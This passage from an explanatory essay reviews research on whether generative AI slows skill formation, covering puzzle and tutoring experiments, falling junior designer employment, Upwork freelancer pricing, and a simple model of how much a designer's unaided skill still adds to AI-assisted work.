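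All three groups got faster. The rate of correctly placed objects rose by 1.95 a minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. This order would be expected if help replaces practice, but the evidence for a difference between cheap help and no help is weak (one-sided p ≈ 0.1). At the end, people who had cheap help were as accurate as the others but slower, taking 112 seconds per puzzle versus 92 for those who never had help.

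These people hadn't lost any skill, but they had missed some of the improvement that practice brings.

Wu and colleagues also measured the share of time people spent thinking on their own before asking for help. People with a larger share improved slightly more, while the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. Someone who thinks for two minutes before asking has still practised. But people chose how long to think, so this comparison has the same weakness as the ones based on chat logs.

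The puzzle results were nearly the opposite of the cover letter results. People who never asked for help nearly doubled their speed, so practice clearly helped. The AI's answers taught very little, because people can't learn how to solve the next puzzle just from seeing that an object belongs in third place.

### Assigning people to a way of using AI

The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) separates experiments that only give people access to AI from those that assign a way of using it. It points out that participants in the essay and coding studies sorted themselves into good and bad patterns of use.

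Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign people to use AI in different ways. Contractor and Reyes found six, and in four of them, pushing learners towards explanations or more active study raised their later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. In one of these, about 1,000 school pupils practised mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that, compared with the controls, pupils with unrestricted GPT-4 did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on an exam without it. Pupils whose version gave hints and withheld answers did better on the exam than those with the unrestricted version.

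Coaching had the opposite effect in Kumar and colleagues' creativity tests. Everyone in those tests saw the same kind of ready-made advice, whatever they had written. The advantage of hints may therefore depend on whether they respond to the learner's own attempt.

AI doesn't usually harm learning in these experiments. Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other experiments in which students used AI while learning, and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations on unaided tests (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). But many of the tools were tutors researchers had designed for teaching, so the result may not apply to image generators, which are designed to produce pictures.

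### Junior designers and routine work

Junior designers get much of their practice from routine tasks, such as adapting one advertisement to ten formats. Generative AI now does some of these tasks. *The Cost of the Shortcut*, a report from D&AD (2026), a non-profit that runs design and advertising awards, warns in its chapter "The work was the training" that the entry-level jobs that trained future creative leaders are disappearing.

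According to AdNews' *AI is faster and cheaper but still produces average creative* (2026), the report draws on 197 interviews with creative leaders in 30 countries and more than 10,000 award entries. Shutterstock Studios, part of a company that sells images, sponsored it. Creative leaders know whom they are hiring, but their interviews can't show whether juniors who do get jobs are learning less, and nobody tested the juniors.

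Employment figures support part of the warning. Creative Boom reports that people aged 25 and under made up 11.8% of staff at British advertising agencies in the industry's latest census, down from 17.4% three years earlier. Creative Bloq's *Are junior creative roles really disappearing?* (2026) adds that the share of agencies that had taken on graduate trainees in the past year fell from 56% to 43.4%.

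AI may not be the main cause. Creative Bloq also mentions a government review that found a million young people in Britain out of work, so the problem may extend beyond agencies. Creative Boom reports that the share of American advertising and public relations jobs held by workers in their early twenties fell from 10.5% in 2019 to 6.5% five years later, and some of that period came before the new AI tools. Adobe's *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026) reports that American job postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026. However, Adobe sells AI design tools, and total postings can rise while junior postings fall.

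In the equation, a graduate who never gets a junior job has a very small p. One who gets a job and works with a generator may have a small p and a large e, but it isn't clear that beginners can make good use of the examples. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Similarly, a senior designer may see why a generated layout works when a junior sees only that it looks good.

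### Clients who give less weight to skill

Freelancers decide for themselves how much to practise, and one reason to practise is that clients pay for skill. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, studied whether clients still pay for it. They followed 49,610 freelancers on the job site Upwork, in design and many other fields, through 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

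Researchers trained a model to predict how many contracts each freelancer would get, and measured how much the prediction depended on signs of skill, such as education, portfolio and past ratings, and how much on price. They compared fields where AI can do much of the work with fields where it can't, before and after ChatGPT appeared. The weight of the signs of skill fell by about 7.8% in the most exposed fields relative to unexposed ones, while the weight of price rose by about 1.1%. Work also shifted towards cheaper freelancers, and the changes were largest at the end of the study period.

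Siddiq and Zhang think AI makes freelancers' work more alike, so clients see less reason to pay for a better freelancer. Clients may instead value skill as much as ever but trust profiles less, because a portfolio made with a generator is weaker evidence of what its owner can do. These explanations are hard to separate using the data. Siddiq and Zhang also saw most of each profile only as it stood in March 2026, and their data left out people who had closed their accounts.

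A fall of 7.8% leaves most of the weight on skill in place, but if the fall continues, freelancers will gain less from each hour of practice. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) argues that this could reinforce itself, because falling demand pushes freelancers to learn only what they need to survive this month, which makes their skills easier to replace. *Upskilling with Generative AI* (2026) found that freelancers have trouble proving to clients the skills they learn from AI, so they may struggle to benefit from them.

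Beginners could gain from the same change. UCLA Anderson Review describes more work going to cheaper, less experienced freelancers who use AI. That work would at least give them real briefs and clients, which juniors at agencies are finding harder to get.

### Whether unaided skill still matters

One could argue that unaided skill no longer matters much if designers will always have generative AI, just as few people worry that accountants are slow at long division. A theatre wants a good poster, and a designer who can't draw but reliably produces one has done the job. Time spent practising drawing might be better spent on understanding the play or talking to the director.

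Whether this is right depends on how much the assisted work still relies on the person's skill. Let the score of an assisted poster be

$$Y=\lambda S+T$$

where T is what the tool contributes and λ is how much each point of the designer's own skill still adds. In the earlier table λ was 1, so every point of lost skill cost a point of quality. If λ is 0, the designer can forget everything and the posters will be just as good.

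For drawing, λ may already be low. Illustrators' scores without AI barely predicted their scores with it, and professional artists were only slightly better than laypeople at writing prompts. But the tasks involved single pictures and short prompts, and none required revising work over several rounds to satisfy a client.

The usual reply is that people need the skill to judge and direct what AI produces. A designer who has never set type by hand may not notice badly spaced letters in a generated title, and so wouldn't ask for them to be fixed. Shen and Tamkin's trial gives this reply some support. Developers who had used AI fell furthest behind at finding errors, the skill they would need most to check an AI's code. Harder skills can also build on basic ones, as algebra builds on fractions, so a beginner who skips the basics may never develop useful judgment.

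Better tools could change λ in either direction. A generator that makes fewer mistakes leaves less for a designer to catch, which lowers λ. But an article on UX Tigers, in a section labelled as speculation, argues that the next generation of AI will give the most talented people the advantage again. That could happen if every competitor has the same excellent tool and only their choices differ.

Judging and making may also be partly separate skills. Many good film editors can't act, and an art director can reject a drawing they couldn't have made. D&AD recommends redesigning junior jobs around critique and cultural awareness, which assumes that people can learn to judge design without years of producing it. The cover-letter experiments give some reason to hope this is true, since participants learned from looking alone, but what they learned was easy to see.

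Researchers could test D&AD's idea with two groups of design students. One group would spend a term making posters by hand, while the other criticised and corrected generated ones. Both would then try to find and fix the faults in a new set. If the second group did as well as the first, agencies could replace much of the lost routine work with critique. If it did worse, junior designers would need to keep making some posters by hand, even if they expected always to work with a generator.
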